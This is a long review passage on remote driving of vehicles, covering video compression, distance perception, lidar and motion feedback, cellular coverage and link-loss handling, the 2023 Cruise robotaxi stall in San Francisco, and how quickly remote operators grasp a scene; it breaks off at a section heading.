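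Signs and lights improved by up to 5.5 decibels (dB) compared with the two-level method, while roads, cars and pedestrians kept at least their original quality. If this is the usual measure of picture error, a 5.5 dB gain cuts the average squared error to a little over a quarter of its previous level. It measures how closely the picture matches the original, not how much earlier a person could read a sign. The footage came from a driving simulator, which can label every pixel correctly.

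Neumeier removed detail from the less important areas before encoding, using a filter that smooths texture but keeps edges. Keeping only the lane ahead sharp saved an average of 317 kbit/s across the clips. Also keeping other vehicles and pedestrians sharp, using a fast object detector to find them, reduced the saving to 270 kbit/s.

The choice of detector also involves a trade-off between accuracy and delay. The fast detector took 19 ms per picture, while a more accurate one took 325 ms, which is longer than the total video delay of most systems researchers have timed.

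In a second survey, 226 people rated 192 filtered clips of the eight scenes that had been acceptable before. They considered 57 good enough for driving, but only 22 of those used the stronger compression that the method was meant to allow. *Data rate reduction for video streams in teleoperated driving* (2022), the journal paper on this work, also reports that every scene had at least one such version. These versions needed 247 kbit/s less than before. Neumeier describes this as 60% of the original bandwidth, but the eight scenes had needed an average of 594 kbit/s, so the saving looks closer to 40%.

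Donnelly and colleagues went further and replaced the natural picture with a simplified one. Their software finds people, bicycles and vehicles, gives each group its own shade of grey and sends a small greyscale image. The operator's computer then colours people red, bicycles green and vehicles blue. Each image is independent of the others, so lost data cannot cause ghosting. At 10 images a second and 500 kbit/s, the median glass-to-glass latency was 198 ms on a weak 4G signal. Finding the road users took an average of 36 ms of that. A smaller detector needed only 7 ms, but the team rejected it because it made more mistakes.

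The team judged clarity by comparing images. People's outlines remained clear enough to show how their arms and legs moved, but a greyscale image cannot show the colour of a traffic light. A lorry becomes a patch of blue, which would probably hide its hazard lights and open tailgate.

Region-of-interest compression and highlighting both rely on software to identify what is important. This is a weakness when the operator supports an automated vehicle, which often needs help because its software cannot interpret something. If a detector misses a person lying in the road, the encoder will treat that part of the picture as background. Dror and Hadar's method is safer in this respect because it still sends a coarse picture of everything. Operators would also benefit from a button that sends one sharp, unprocessed image when the vehicle has stopped, since a delay of a second or two then matters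 little.

### Why distance is hard to judge on a flat screen

A camera and a monitor change the geometry of the view, so more data would not restore everything. Drivers judge distance partly by the apparent size of familiar things. If a picture covering 84° fills a 24-inch monitor 60 cm from the operator, things near the middle of the screen appear about half the size they would through a windscreen, as if they were about twice as far away.

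Camera height also affects how far away things appear. People judge the distance to a point on the road partly by how far it lies below the horizon, which depends on the height of their eyes. Kuczma and colleagues used cameras 0.6 m above the ground, about half the eye height of a seated driver. An operator who judged the road as if from a driver's seat would think a line 5 m ahead was about 10 m away. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, cite research on rear-view cameras in which both high and low mounting positions made people misjudge distances.

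These calculations show the direction of the error, but practised operators learn to correct much of it. An approaching object's image grows at the same relative rate on any screen, so in principle operators can judge the time until they reach it more accurately than its distance. Parking, stopping at a line and passing close to a lorry, however, depend on judging distance.

When a driver in the vehicle moves their head, near objects shift against far ones, which helps them judge depth. A remote operator who leans sideways sees no such shift because the camera does not move with them. For the same reason, they cannot lean to see round a parked van.

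Two cameras side by side can restore stereo vision, but they help only at short range. The two cameras in *Monoscopic vs. Stereoscopic Views and Display Types in the Teleoperation* (2021), a study of small ground robots, each produce a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 71°. With the lenses 6.5 cm apart, roughly like human eyes, moving an object from 5 to 5.5 m away changes the offset between its positions in the two pictures by about one pixel. Moving it from 50 to 55 m away changes the offset by a tenth of a pixel, which the operator would barely see. Stereo could help with parking, but hardly with judging a gap in traffic, and it doubles the number of pixels the vehicle has to send.

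*In-Device Feedback in Immersive Head-Mounted Displays for Distance Perception During Teleoperation* (2022) notes that sonar, laser and lidar (a laser scanner that maps the surroundings), which measure distance directly, can give more accurate distances than video. However, their measurements are hard to show without cluttering the screen.

### Adding a view from above

Kuczma and colleagues tested whether lidar helps people drive a real vehicle remotely. Eighteen people, mostly students with little experience of remote driving, steered the vehicle round a course of about 40 by 10 m in a car park. They parked between cones, made a tight turn, weaved round obstacles and stopped at a line. Each person drove once with ordinary camera pictures, once with a view built only from lidar points, and once with the front camera picture beside an overhead lidar view. All three displays included a line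 showing where the current steering angle would take the vehicle.

| Average result | Cameras | Lidar only | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Distance from centre of parking space | 152 cm | 187 cm | 145 cm |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 43 | 48 | 35 |
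| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 65 | 51 | 78 |

The view from above cut the stopping error by about 40%, as one would expect, since it shows the gap between the bumper and the line without distortion. Kuczma and colleagues do not report whether the difference was statistically significant. If the ranges they give are standard errors, the difference is about 1.8 times its own uncertainty, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

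The combined display's other gains over cameras were mostly subjective. Drivers found it significantly more usable than cameras alone, but the lower workload and shorter lap time could have been due to chance. It had slightly more collisions than the cameras, and no difference in collisions was significant, so Kuczma and colleagues go too far in concluding that it maximises safety margins. Lidar alone was the worst display for everything except stopping.

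To keep the lidar display clear, the software also treated everything up to 0.2 m high as ground and removed those points, so most kerbs and low debris would disappear. The vehicle averaged less than walking pace, over a short-range video link in the same car park, so the results are weak evidence about driving on streets.

Schrank and colleagues studied remote assistance, where the operator has to judge a scene but not steer. Thirty-seven people watched a simulated junction where an automated shuttle had stopped because the traffic light had failed. They looked for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pressed a button to let the shuttle turn left. They saw the junction from the driver's position, from above and behind the shuttle, or from directly overhead. Half of the trials took place in fog with 25 m visibility. In half of the trials, boxes on the screen marked the relevant road users.

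The camera position had no significant overall effect on collisions, on the distance to oncoming traffic or on situation awareness. People decided faster with the overhead view than with the view from behind. Schrank and colleagues had expected both raised views to work better than the driver's view, and they concluded that the best view depends on the situation.

Fog made people choose smaller gaps in traffic and caused more collisions. An oncoming car at 40 km/h covers 25 m in just over two seconds, which leaves little time to judge a gap. Boxes marking the traffic brought performance in fog back to about the clear-weather level, although people took longer to decide with them. A simulator can always put the boxes in the right place. On a real road, fog could also hide a cyclist from some of the vehicle's sensors, and an operator who relies on the boxes may mistake an unmarked space for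 a gap.

A real shuttle also has no camera 30 m overhead, so the operator would need roadside cameras or a view that software reconstructs from the vehicle's own sensors. The reconstructed view would have gaps wherever another vehicle blocks the sensors.

In *Far Out*, a doctoral thesis at LMU Munich, Graf (2024) designed the Predictive Corridor, a predictive display meant to counter weak depth perception as well as delay. It shows the vehicle's likely position and the area the vehicle would still drive through if the connection failed. An operator can then see whether a parked car lies inside that area without estimating the distance in metres.

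### Wider views and headsets

Drivers use peripheral vision to notice things such as movement at the kerb and how fast the road flows past. A wider picture can restore some of this for a remote operator. Bernhard, Klem and colleagues (2021) studied cameras that replace rear-view mirrors, and the title of their paper, *Wider is better but sharper is not*, gives their conclusion. This suggests that, on a limited uplink, a wide, moderately sharp picture may be a better use of the data than a narrow, very sharp one. But the finding applies to the view behind the car, where the driver mainly needs to notice other vehicles, whereas reading a traffic light ahead needs a sharp picture.

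A headset can surround the operator with the picture and let them look around by turning their head, but evidence that this improves remote operation is limited. *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compared virtual reality with other displays in several simulated tasks, using volunteers untrained as remote operators. The groups were too small to reveal subtle differences between displays, and the headset's limited field of view may have hidden alerts at the edge of the display. The devices also differed in several ways at once, so the studies could measure only the combined effect.

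Headset video also takes up uplink capacity. To show a new direction as soon as the operator turns, the station must already have the whole panorama, most of which goes unseen. Sending only the direction the operator is facing saves data, but each turn then delays the picture by a network round trip and a new encoding.

For monitors, Graf tried software that predicts which camera to display from the operator's head position and the area they are looking at. This frees the operator's hands and could save data if the vehicle sent only the predicted camera's video in full quality. A wrong prediction would delay the operator when a quick response matters most, so the vehicle would still need to send a basic picture from the other cameras.

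### Speed, steering feel and motion

A remote driver can read the speed on a display but does not feel it. Practice improves people's estimates of speed, at least for a time. Zhao, Nybacka and Drugge found that sound and vibration also help. They tested 30 people at low speed on rough ground and 22 in livelier driving. A moving seat helped drivers notice the road surface, and people liked motion, sound and vibration together best, but the motion did not significantly improve driving performance in the livelier test.

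Restoring sound for the operator takes far less data than a camera stream. Sound may help with more than judging speed, because a siren or a shout can come from somewhere no camera points.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology compared driving a real vehicle at low speed from inside it with driving it remotely, with and without a system that reproduced its movements. Schippers, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *A Motion for No Motion*, call this motion feedback redundant at low speed. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) reports that remote driving was significantly worse than driving in the vehicle, in both performance and experience, with or without the feedback. Remote stations for car parks and industrial sites may therefore gain nothing from a moving platform. Whether motion feedback helps at higher speeds is still an open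 question.

Steering feel seems to matter more to drivers. In *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* (2024), Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues had people drive the same research vehicle from inside and from a remote station. The steering wheel gave no resistance, a smooth calculated resistance, or a resistance that software derived from the steering motor's electric current, which also conveyed bumps and gravel. Drivers found driving significantly less pleasant without resistance in both places. They preferred a lighter wheel at the remote station than in the vehicle.

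The drivers went more slowly, strayed further from their lane and reversed the steering more often when driving remotely than when in the vehicle. They also turned the wheel further when weaving between cones, which exposed the vehicle to stronger sideways forces. A driver in the vehicle would feel these forces and probably ease off. These differences remained even though the station was better equipped than most, with good monitors, stereo sound and a glass-to-glass latency of about 120 ms. Delay and missing sensations acted together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

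Papaioannou and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that passengers felt significantly more motion sickness with a remote driver than with one in the vehicle, and attributed the difference to faster steering movements.

Equipment has so far helped most with single, well-defined judgements. A top view made stopping more accurate, boxes helped people find road users in simulated fog, and sound improved the sense of speed. None of the equipment in these tests enabled remote drivers to drive as smoothly or keep to a lane as accurately as drivers in the vehicle.

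Experience may narrow the remaining gap. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), harsh braking was one of the most frequent problems, and remote drivers with less than 200 km of practice needed significantly more interventions. Sixty-three percent of the sharp steering movements began at more than 12 mph. Experienced drivers said they drove more defensively and looked for other road users earlier, and that this took extra mental effort.

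## Cellular coverage and lost connections

The delays and picture quality described so far apply when the vehicle has a working connection. During a drive, signal strength and network load change from one street to the next, and sometimes the connection fails. Researchers measure how often this happens by driving long distances with modems in their cars and logging network performance.

### The German drive tests of 2017

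In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues tested Vodafone's network over about 5,200 km of driving on all types of road in Germany between May and December 2017. One phone app timed pings, which are tiny messages that a server returns at once, and another measured latency and data rates. A vehicle gateway, a modem installed in the car with one antenna on the roof and another in the boot, measured data rates over 354 km.

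The team compared the results with four minimum requirements for remote driving.

| Requirement | Pass mark | Basis for the mark | Measurements that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time | Under 250 ms | Five people in a simulator | 96% |
| Jitter | Under 150 ms | The same five people | 95–96% |
| Uplink | Above 3 Mbit/s | Three camera streams at 1 Mbit/s each | 87% with a phone, 98% with the gateway |
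| Downlink | Above 0.25 Mbit/s | One command every 10 ms | 95% with a phone, 99% with the gateway |

The 250 ms threshold has a weak basis. Five people steered round pylons in a simulator and found controlled driving nearly impossible above 300 ms. The team then subtracted 50 ms for the vehicle's sensors and actuators, leaving 250 ms for the network, but most vehicles need far more than 50 ms. The Munich Audi needs about 200 ms, which would leave only 100 ms for the network. The median round trip of 55 ms would still be under that, but probably fewer than 96% of the measurements would.

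The gateway did better than the phone partly because of its antennas. On a route the team drove with both, the gateway had a median uplink of 20 Mbit/s and the phone 13 Mbit/s. The gateway stayed on LTE throughout, while the phone dropped to EDGE, a much older and slower technology, in 9% of measurements. A remotely driven vehicle would have proper antennas, so 98% is the more relevant figure, but it comes from far fewer roads.

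The team ran each measurement separately, so the pings crossed a nearly empty connection. During remote driving, the vehicle's video fills the uplink and packets queue. The 96% is therefore probably too optimistic for a vehicle sending video.

### Why 96% of measurements is not 96% of journeys

The ping tests lasted about 25 hours. If the slow 4% of measurements took up 4% of the time, the connection was too slow for about an hour in total. The 96% figure would be the same whether that hour consisted of many short episodes or a few long ones, but the effect on journeys would differ. With evenly spread ten-second episodes, there would be one about every four minutes, and almost every 20-minute journey would include at least one. With five-minute episodes, there would be only 12, and about four in five journeys would include none.

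Real connection failures cluster because the signal is weak in the same places every day and cells are busy at the same hours. A dead spot affects only the people who drive through it, and it affects commuters on every trip, so a national average is a poor guide to a particular route.

The connection also has to meet all the requirements at once. With the phone, 96% of measurements met the latency requirement and 87% met the uplink speed requirement. The connection would therefore have been good enough for remote driving between 83% of the time, if the two kinds of failure never coincided, and 87% of the time, if every latency failure coincided with an uplink failure.

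The slowest pings matter more than the share that passed. About 1% of the pings took longer than a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in one second.

### Changing cells, crowded cells and tall buildings

As a vehicle moves, the network passes it from one cell to the next, usually when a neighbouring signal becomes stronger than the current one by a set margin. This handover is normally brief. Lauridsen and colleagues, cited by Neumeier and colleagues, measured an average of about 40 ms over 19,000 km of LTE drives. Fezeu and colleagues found a similar effect on video in Minneapolis, where the network delay per picture rose from just under 50 ms before a handover to 89 ms during it, then fell to 42 ms afterwards.

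Handovers cause longer delays when they follow each other closely. On a city loop, the Minneapolis car sometimes switched to a new cell and back to the old one within 15 seconds, which raised the delay by 56 to 85%. The worst delays, when pictures arrived seconds late, coincided with several handovers in quick succession. The car switched back and forth mainly while turning, and the team did not see this on a straight road. This is a problem because a remote driver most needs an up-to-date picture when turning across a junction.

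A vehicle that leaves LTE coverage may also fall back to an older radio technology. In the German tests, a change of technology raised latency by about 15% and cut the median uplink from 12 to 3 Mbit/s, right at the pass mark. The size of this effect is uncertain, though its direction is plausible, because the phone recorded only 19 such changes and some of its technology labels look wrong. It logged a median uplink of 3.5 Mbit/s on EDGE, several times more than EDGE can carry.

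In a crowded cell, the base station divides its capacity among all connected devices. When Fezeu and colleagues had two vehicles send data through the same network at once, each received about half the radio capacity it got alone, and the median delay more than doubled. Both vehicles were sending raw lidar data at 277 Mbit/s, far more than the uplink could carry, so the test shows how a cell shares its capacity but not how many ordinary video streams it can handle.

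For *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026) drove through urban, suburban and rural areas with modems on two commercial 5G networks and found that signal strength alone could not predict uplink latency or reliability. Far from a mast, a modem may already be transmitting at full power, so it cannot raise its power to send more data. The mast transmits with much more power, so downloads can work well where video uploads stall.

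Buildings also block the signal. Cauchi and colleagues drove a car at an average of 30 km/h through the Modena Automotive Smart Area (MASA), a part of the city that researchers have fitted with roadside radio units. The car sent every video packet over both commercial 5G and ITS-G5, the short-range roadside radio. The ITS-G5 copy arrived first in 96.7% of cases.

Roadside radio delivered nearly all packets along streets with a clear view of a roadside unit, but stopped almost abruptly behind buildings and beyond the units' range. 5G delivered nearly all packets on most of the route, but the share fell to about 90% among tall buildings and at complicated junctions. In the southern part of the route, the 5G signal was at times too weak for the car to log.

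Losing one packet in ten is serious for video, since a 1% loss made the slalom impossible in den Ouden and colleagues' simulation. Cauchi and colleagues conclude that remote driving is feasible in Modena with both links combined, but they base this on typical delays and give no figure in milliseconds for the slowest ones.

### Slow moments on newer networks

Typical latency has changed little since 2017. The German median round trip was 55 ms, and Testouri and colleagues measured an average of 47 ms over 5G in Luxembourg in 2025. Provost and colleagues found that loop delays varied by similar amounts on both networks, with the middle half spanning 65 ms on 4G and 56 ms on 5G. However, their car was stationary, so it never changed cells or drove out of coverage.

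Long delays still occurred in the drive tests of *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024), where 1.1% of the samples from one mobile network operator took longer than two seconds, possibly because of gaps in coverage.

| Drive test | Connection | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neumeier and colleagues | Mostly LTE, all types of road | 4% of round trips over 250 ms, 1% over 1 s |
| *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* | One operator, rural roads | 1.1% of samples over 2 s |
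| Fezeu and colleagues | 5G, lightly compressed video, city | 8.7% of pictures over 500 ms, with peaks of 4 s |
| Cauchi and colleagues | 5G, city | About 10% of packets lost at the worst spots |
| Cauchi and colleagues | Roadside radio, city | No reception away from the roadside units |

The rows show that delays of a second or more still occur on ordinary drives, so a remotely operated vehicle needs a planned response to them. The rows are not a ranking, because a ping is much smaller than a video frame and the roads differed.

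### What happens when the link drops

A vehicle can detect a broken link only by noticing that messages have stopped arriving. Designers therefore have the two ends exchange a small "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, even when there is nothing else to send. In VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, requirement *UC2_R_4* calls for the connection to close after 500 ms without a heartbeat, and another requirement calls for a safety stop when driving commands arrive 150 ms late.

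A link can also fail in only one direction. In one of the project's test cases, heartbeats and commands get through but the video does not, and the connection is expected to stay open. Under that rule alone, the vehicle would keep obeying an operator who could not see the road, so the vehicle or the station needs to check the age of the video separately.

A car keeps following its last command until the timer runs out, and at 50 km/h it travels 2 m in 150 ms and 7 m in 500 ms. A shorter timer reduces this distance but causes needless stops. An ordinary handover of about 40 ms would not trigger either of the VALU3S timers, but a round trip of more than a second could. If the slowest 1% of the German pings had come in ten-second episodes, a remotely driven car could have stopped about every 17 minutes.

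Once the timer runs out, a car with nobody driving it has to brake. Braking at 3.4 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 4 seconds and 28 m, in addition to the distance covered while waiting. Without sensors and software that can follow the lane, the car can only hold the wheel straight or keep it at its last angle. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car that went straight for 28 m would end up about 4 m from its intended path, more than the width of a lane.

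A remotely driven car that stops after losing its connection also risks being hit from behind, because the following driver sees no red light or pedestrian and so has no reason to expect it to stop. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this with drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city street. At about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another, they made the front vehicle brake to a standstill as if it had lost its connection. In the version below, the following driver brakes at 3.4 m/s² after a fixed reaction time.

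| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions when the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions at half that braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

These percentages are shares of simulated scenes, not estimates of how often such crashes would happen on the road. Many scenes show the same two vehicles at slightly different moments, and the simulation does not account for how often links fail. A second model of the following driver gave higher shares, up to 86%. Brettin and colleagues claim only that such collisions are plausible, and their results support that.

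Gentler braking makes a collision from behind less likely but increases the risk of hitting something in front. Halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance from 28 to 56 m, and nobody is watching the road while the car covers it. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the operator sees the path the vehicle would take while braking and drives so that the path stays clear. Brettin and colleagues object that a long corridor would force the operator to drive very slowly, while a short one would require hard braking. A person hidden behind a parked van could also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

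Ordinary driver aids cannot take over when the remote operator loses connection. Automatic emergency braking reacts only when a collision is imminent, and it does not steer the car along the road. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control need a person to supervise them, which the remote operator, the only person supervising, can no longer do.

### Why a self-driving vehicle copes better

A remotely driven vehicle has no driver once it loses its link. An automated driving system can steer and brake without the link, so a robotaxi that loses contact on an ordinary street can carry on or find a place to stop. The operator's advice may come late, but the vehicle does not need it to avoid a collision.

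This advantage can disappear when the vehicle most needs help. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle. A remote operator takes over and drives it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle. The automated system might still stop it safely, but the system is outside the conditions in which its designers have shown that it works.

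Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using a system built for that purpose. They note that BSI's guidance also calls for enough onboard capability to do this, even in vehicles that do not normally drive themselves, and that stopping in a straight line is described there as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. This makes the main question how well the vehicle can stop, which its manufacturer can test, rather than how reliable the network is, which the manufacturer cannot control.

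Requiring vehicles to be able to stop safely without a connection would limit where remote operators could help. A vehicle that could not do this in a construction site, for example, would have to avoid the site. Remote driving would then expand the area where automated vehicles can operate by less than its supporters hope. However, a simple system that only has to stop the vehicle may work in places where the full driving system does not.

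### Driving only where the network is good

Operators can reduce lost links by restricting vehicles to roads with good coverage, a practice known as whitelisting. Neumeier and colleagues tried this on a 5 km ring around the old centre of Ingolstadt, which had LTE coverage throughout. They drove four laps in about an hour, during afternoon commuter traffic. The median round trip was 31 ms and the longest 71 ms. The uplink never fell below about 4.9 Mbit/s, close to the 5 Mbit/s limit they had set for the test. The modem switched cells within the same technology 16 times and switched technology 5 times, with no visible effect.

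The result is encouraging, but 20 km is a short test. If the network failed at random once every 7 km on average, a 20 km drive would have about a 6% chance of avoiding a failure. The team also tested the ring on only one afternoon. They suggest that ordinary cars could keep measuring the network and update a shared map, so that remotely driven vehicles could reroute before reaching an area with a poor connection.

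Vay uses whitelisting in its commercial work. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses more than 14,000 km of remote driving by trainees in Las Vegas, with safety drivers on board. Vay required sufficient and stable connectivity, and limited the trainees to streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and without rain. The paper's count of 183 interventions excludes those due to technical failures, so it does not show how often the link failed.

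Proving a low rate of connection failures by driving alone takes a lot of data. According to Brettin and colleagues, a method from Hans and others uses a model to predict the rate in a new area, followed by tests and continued monitoring. A whitelist of approved areas is still a forecast, and a concert or a broken mast can make it wrong within minutes.

### Several networks at once

A vehicle with modems on two networks can keep going when one network fails. If each network failed 4% of the time, and the failures were independent, both would be down only 0.16% of the time. But different mobile operators often put their antennas on the same masts, or serve a valley from the same side, so their signals weaken together. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that problems on the two networks partly coincided in rural areas. In the tests reported in *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas*,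 combining cellular networks gave an outage rate of about one in a thousand, much the same as the best single network.

Combining different kinds of network helped more. In the same rural tests, the vehicle had no outages when it used cellular and satellite links together. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (Ramírez-Arroyo, Peñaherrera-Pulla and Mogensen, 2025) reports tests of two cellular operators and the satellite services Starlink and OneWeb from moving vehicles in Copenhagen. In the city centre, buildings of four or five storeys hid much of the sky, and each satellite service was out between 12 and 21% of the time. Both were out at once about 2% of the time. This is close to the 2.5% expected if the two failed independently, probably because their satellites are in different parts of the sky.

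Satellite links suit open country better than city streets. Dense trees also blocked the sky on the forest route. The OneWeb antenna was a square nearly 90 cm wide, which is large for a car.

If a vehicle has two modems, splitting each picture between two networks is risky, because a delay on either holds up the whole picture. Sending everything on both protects well against a problem on either network but doubles the data use. Switching to the better network uses less data, but the vehicle has to notice the problem first. In one example from Fezeu and colleagues, switching between T-Mobile and Verizon kept the video delay under 100 ms, except when the network speed dropped too suddenly for the software to react.

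Alvarez-Merino and colleagues tested a compromise in which the modem sends data twice only when signal or latency readings worsen. In their rural data, this was almost as reliable as sending everything twice, with far less duplication. They calculated this from recorded drives, so the method has yet to be tried with someone driving a vehicle.

### Reserved capacity

Slicing, which reserves part of a network for certain traffic, protects against congestion, as the Dutch trials showed. *5G Network Slicing as a Service Enabler for the Automotive Sector* (2025) describes a test network whose base station serves a high-priority slice first and gives the remaining capacity to background traffic. Users within a slice still share its capacity, so ten remotely driven cars in one slice would compete for it.

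Fezeu and colleagues point out that network slicing can give video priority but cannot remove poor radio conditions or frequent handovers. Slicing therefore does not help when a hill blocks the vehicle's signal. Vehicle companies also depend on the mobile operator to offer reserved capacity wherever the vehicle drives.

### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On the evening of 11 August 2023, about ten driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in North Beach, San Francisco, and blocked narrow streets. Fortune (2023) reported that other cars had stalled several miles away, near the Outside Lands music festival in Golden Gate Park. A police officer drove one of the cars out of the way but could not get control of the others.

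Cruise first blamed the mobile network, saying in a statement quoted by SFist (2023) that a large festival had limited wireless bandwidth and delayed its connection to the cars. Its government affairs manager told Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, that the festival had affected LTE and the advisers' ability to route cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the police also attributed the connection problems to the festival crowd.

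Five days later, Cruise gave a different account, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). The company said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars queued behind it. The cars started moving again after about 15 minutes. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars.

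The evidence that congestion caused the North Beach jam is weak. It consists of statements from Cruise and the police, with no network measurements, and the police may have been repeating the company's explanation. NBC Bay Area put the festival about four miles away, so its crowd would not have been using the same cells, though it could have strained other parts of the network. People on the street could not have distinguished congestion from a shortage of advisers. SFist reproduced a post by someone who had heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy.

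Near the park, congestion is a more plausible cause, because the festival crowd and the cars were using the same cells. Cruise said its field staff had to move several cars there because of slow data and the number of pedestrians.

Peskin replied that, whatever had disabled the cars, the remote assistants could not reach them in time to move them. Cruise said its cars could drive without help from remote advisers. In North Beach, however, the first car had stopped to ask for help, and the cars behind it were blocked until someone answered.

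## How long an operator needs to understand the scene

Even over a fast, steady connection, an operator needs time to understand the scene. In Nick, Käppler and Deml's *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, 18 volunteers in a Karlsruhe laboratory took about half a minute to answer each request for help from an automated vehicle. Drivers inside partly automated cars usually start to steer or brake about three seconds after a warning. They have an advantage, though, because they are already in the car, and they can turn the wheel without understanding the road.

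### Driving, watching or connecting cold

The time an operator needs to understand the scene depends on what they were doing beforehand. Someone who has been driving a car remotely for ten minutes already knows which lane it is in, what the speed limit is and that there is a cyclist behind, so they only have to notice changes.

Someone who has been watching the car without controlling it also knows the road. Watching may be an advantage at first. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, cites an experiment by Mackenzie and Harris in which people spotted hazards sooner when watching a driving video than when driving. But a watcher's attention fades over a long shift.

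Remote assistants usually connect without having seen the vehicle or its surroundings before, like the agent in Michigan who answered a question about a school bus in Texas. Researchers describe people who have had no part in a task until the automation requires their help as "out of the loop". Mutzenich argues that a remote operator is further out of the loop than a driver who has looked away from the road, because the driver has been in the car.

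### What a newly connected operator has to find out

To learn what people see in a remote scene, Mutzenich showed ten drivers eight videos filmed from a moving car. After each one, they said what was happening and what they thought would happen next. Their answers came to more than 8,000 words, and Mutzenich sorted everything they mentioned into themes.

About 30% of what they said about the present concerned the road's type, its number of lanes and the meaning of its signs. A newly connected operator has to work out the same things, often in an unfamiliar city, as well as where in the road the vehicle is standing.

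The operator then needs to know why the vehicle stopped, and may see the cause without understanding what it means. In one of Mutzenich's videos, an empty council vehicle used for clearing debris stood on the grass verge. A viewer who worked out what it was for could also infer that its driver might be on foot in the road ahead. In another, the car was following a parcel van, and viewers expected the van to stop often.

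A single picture shows where a cyclist is, but the operator has to watch for a while to see how fast and in which direction the cyclist is riding. Pedestrians and other road users made up only 5% of what Mutzenich's viewers mentioned. Mutzenich attributes this to the videos showing few pedestrians, and notes that every viewer mentioned pedestrians when they did appear.

The live feed also doesn't show what happened before it opened, such as a police officer waving cars through a closed lane. Mutzenich's viewers saw at least the few seconds before each question. In early field trials with semi-autonomous vehicles, also cited in the thesis, operators responded to a problem by first turning the cameras to look around, although this took a fixed 18 seconds.

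### What people take in from driving videos

Mutzenich then developed a test of how much people understand from such videos. It uses 16 clips of British roads, from motorways to residential streets, some in fog, low sun or heavy traffic. After each clip, the viewer types answers to three questions. One is about something visible, such as the colour of the traffic lights. Another is about what the scene means, such as why the driver had to leave extra space when overtaking a van. The last is about what may happen next.

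In a trial with 12 people, Mutzenich found that many of the questions were too easy. For example, anyone could explain, without watching the clip, why the sun might be a hazard. Mutzenich rewrote these questions before the main experiment.

In the main experiment, 94 people who had held a driving licence for at least three years took the test online. They got about half the answers right and scored about the same on all three types of question. When Mutzenich counted only the correct answers that people were confident about, the scores fell by more than a quarter, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

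A score of 50% does not mean that people missed half of what an operator needs, because some questions were about details that would rarely matter, such as the type of business the car had just passed. The viewers also answered from memory after the clip ended, while an operator can keep looking. On the other hand, they were at home under no time pressure, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

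Each person saw clips with and without a rear-view picture in the top left corner, and with and without sound. Mutzenich expected both additions to help. Sound made no significant difference, and people did worse with the rear-view picture. The effect of the picture was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in scores. Mutzenich suspects the extra picture distracted people.

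The experiment could show the drawbacks of a rear-view picture but hardly its benefits, because Mutzenich left out any question that only the rear camera could answer. But an operator about to send a stopped taxi round a lorry needs to know whether someone is overtaking from behind. The result supports showing the rear view when it matters for the decision, rather than all the time.

Mutzenich also compared a headset with a monitor in an experiment where 52 people watched 360-degree driving videos, decided what the vehicle should do and pressed a key. They decided faster and more accurately with the headset. Part of the advantage may come from the controls, because people turned their heads to look around with the headset but used a mouse with the monitor. A station with several screens side by side needs no mouse, so the headset's advantage over it might be smaller. Nick and colleagues warn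 that a headset could also tire operators during shifts of several hours.

### How awareness grows with viewing time

Each of Mutzenich's 16 clips had a fixed length, so the scores measure how much people took in but not how quickly. For timing, Mutzenich relies on earlier research with drivers. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people animated clips of varying length, each showing traffic on a three-lane road, and asked them to reconstruct the positions of the other cars. People needed between 7 and 20 seconds to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

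People recognise the general type of a scene in a fraction of a second, so a new operator will quickly see that the car is at a junction in the rain. Working out what everyone there is doing takes much longer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 m in 7 seconds and 278 m in 20 seconds.

Other studies in Mutzenich's review found similar times. Drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of hazards that were just beginning to develop, and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over from an automated car. Novice drivers can take 8 seconds longer than experienced ones to understand the road after an automated car hands over control.

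### Takeover times inside the car and at a distance

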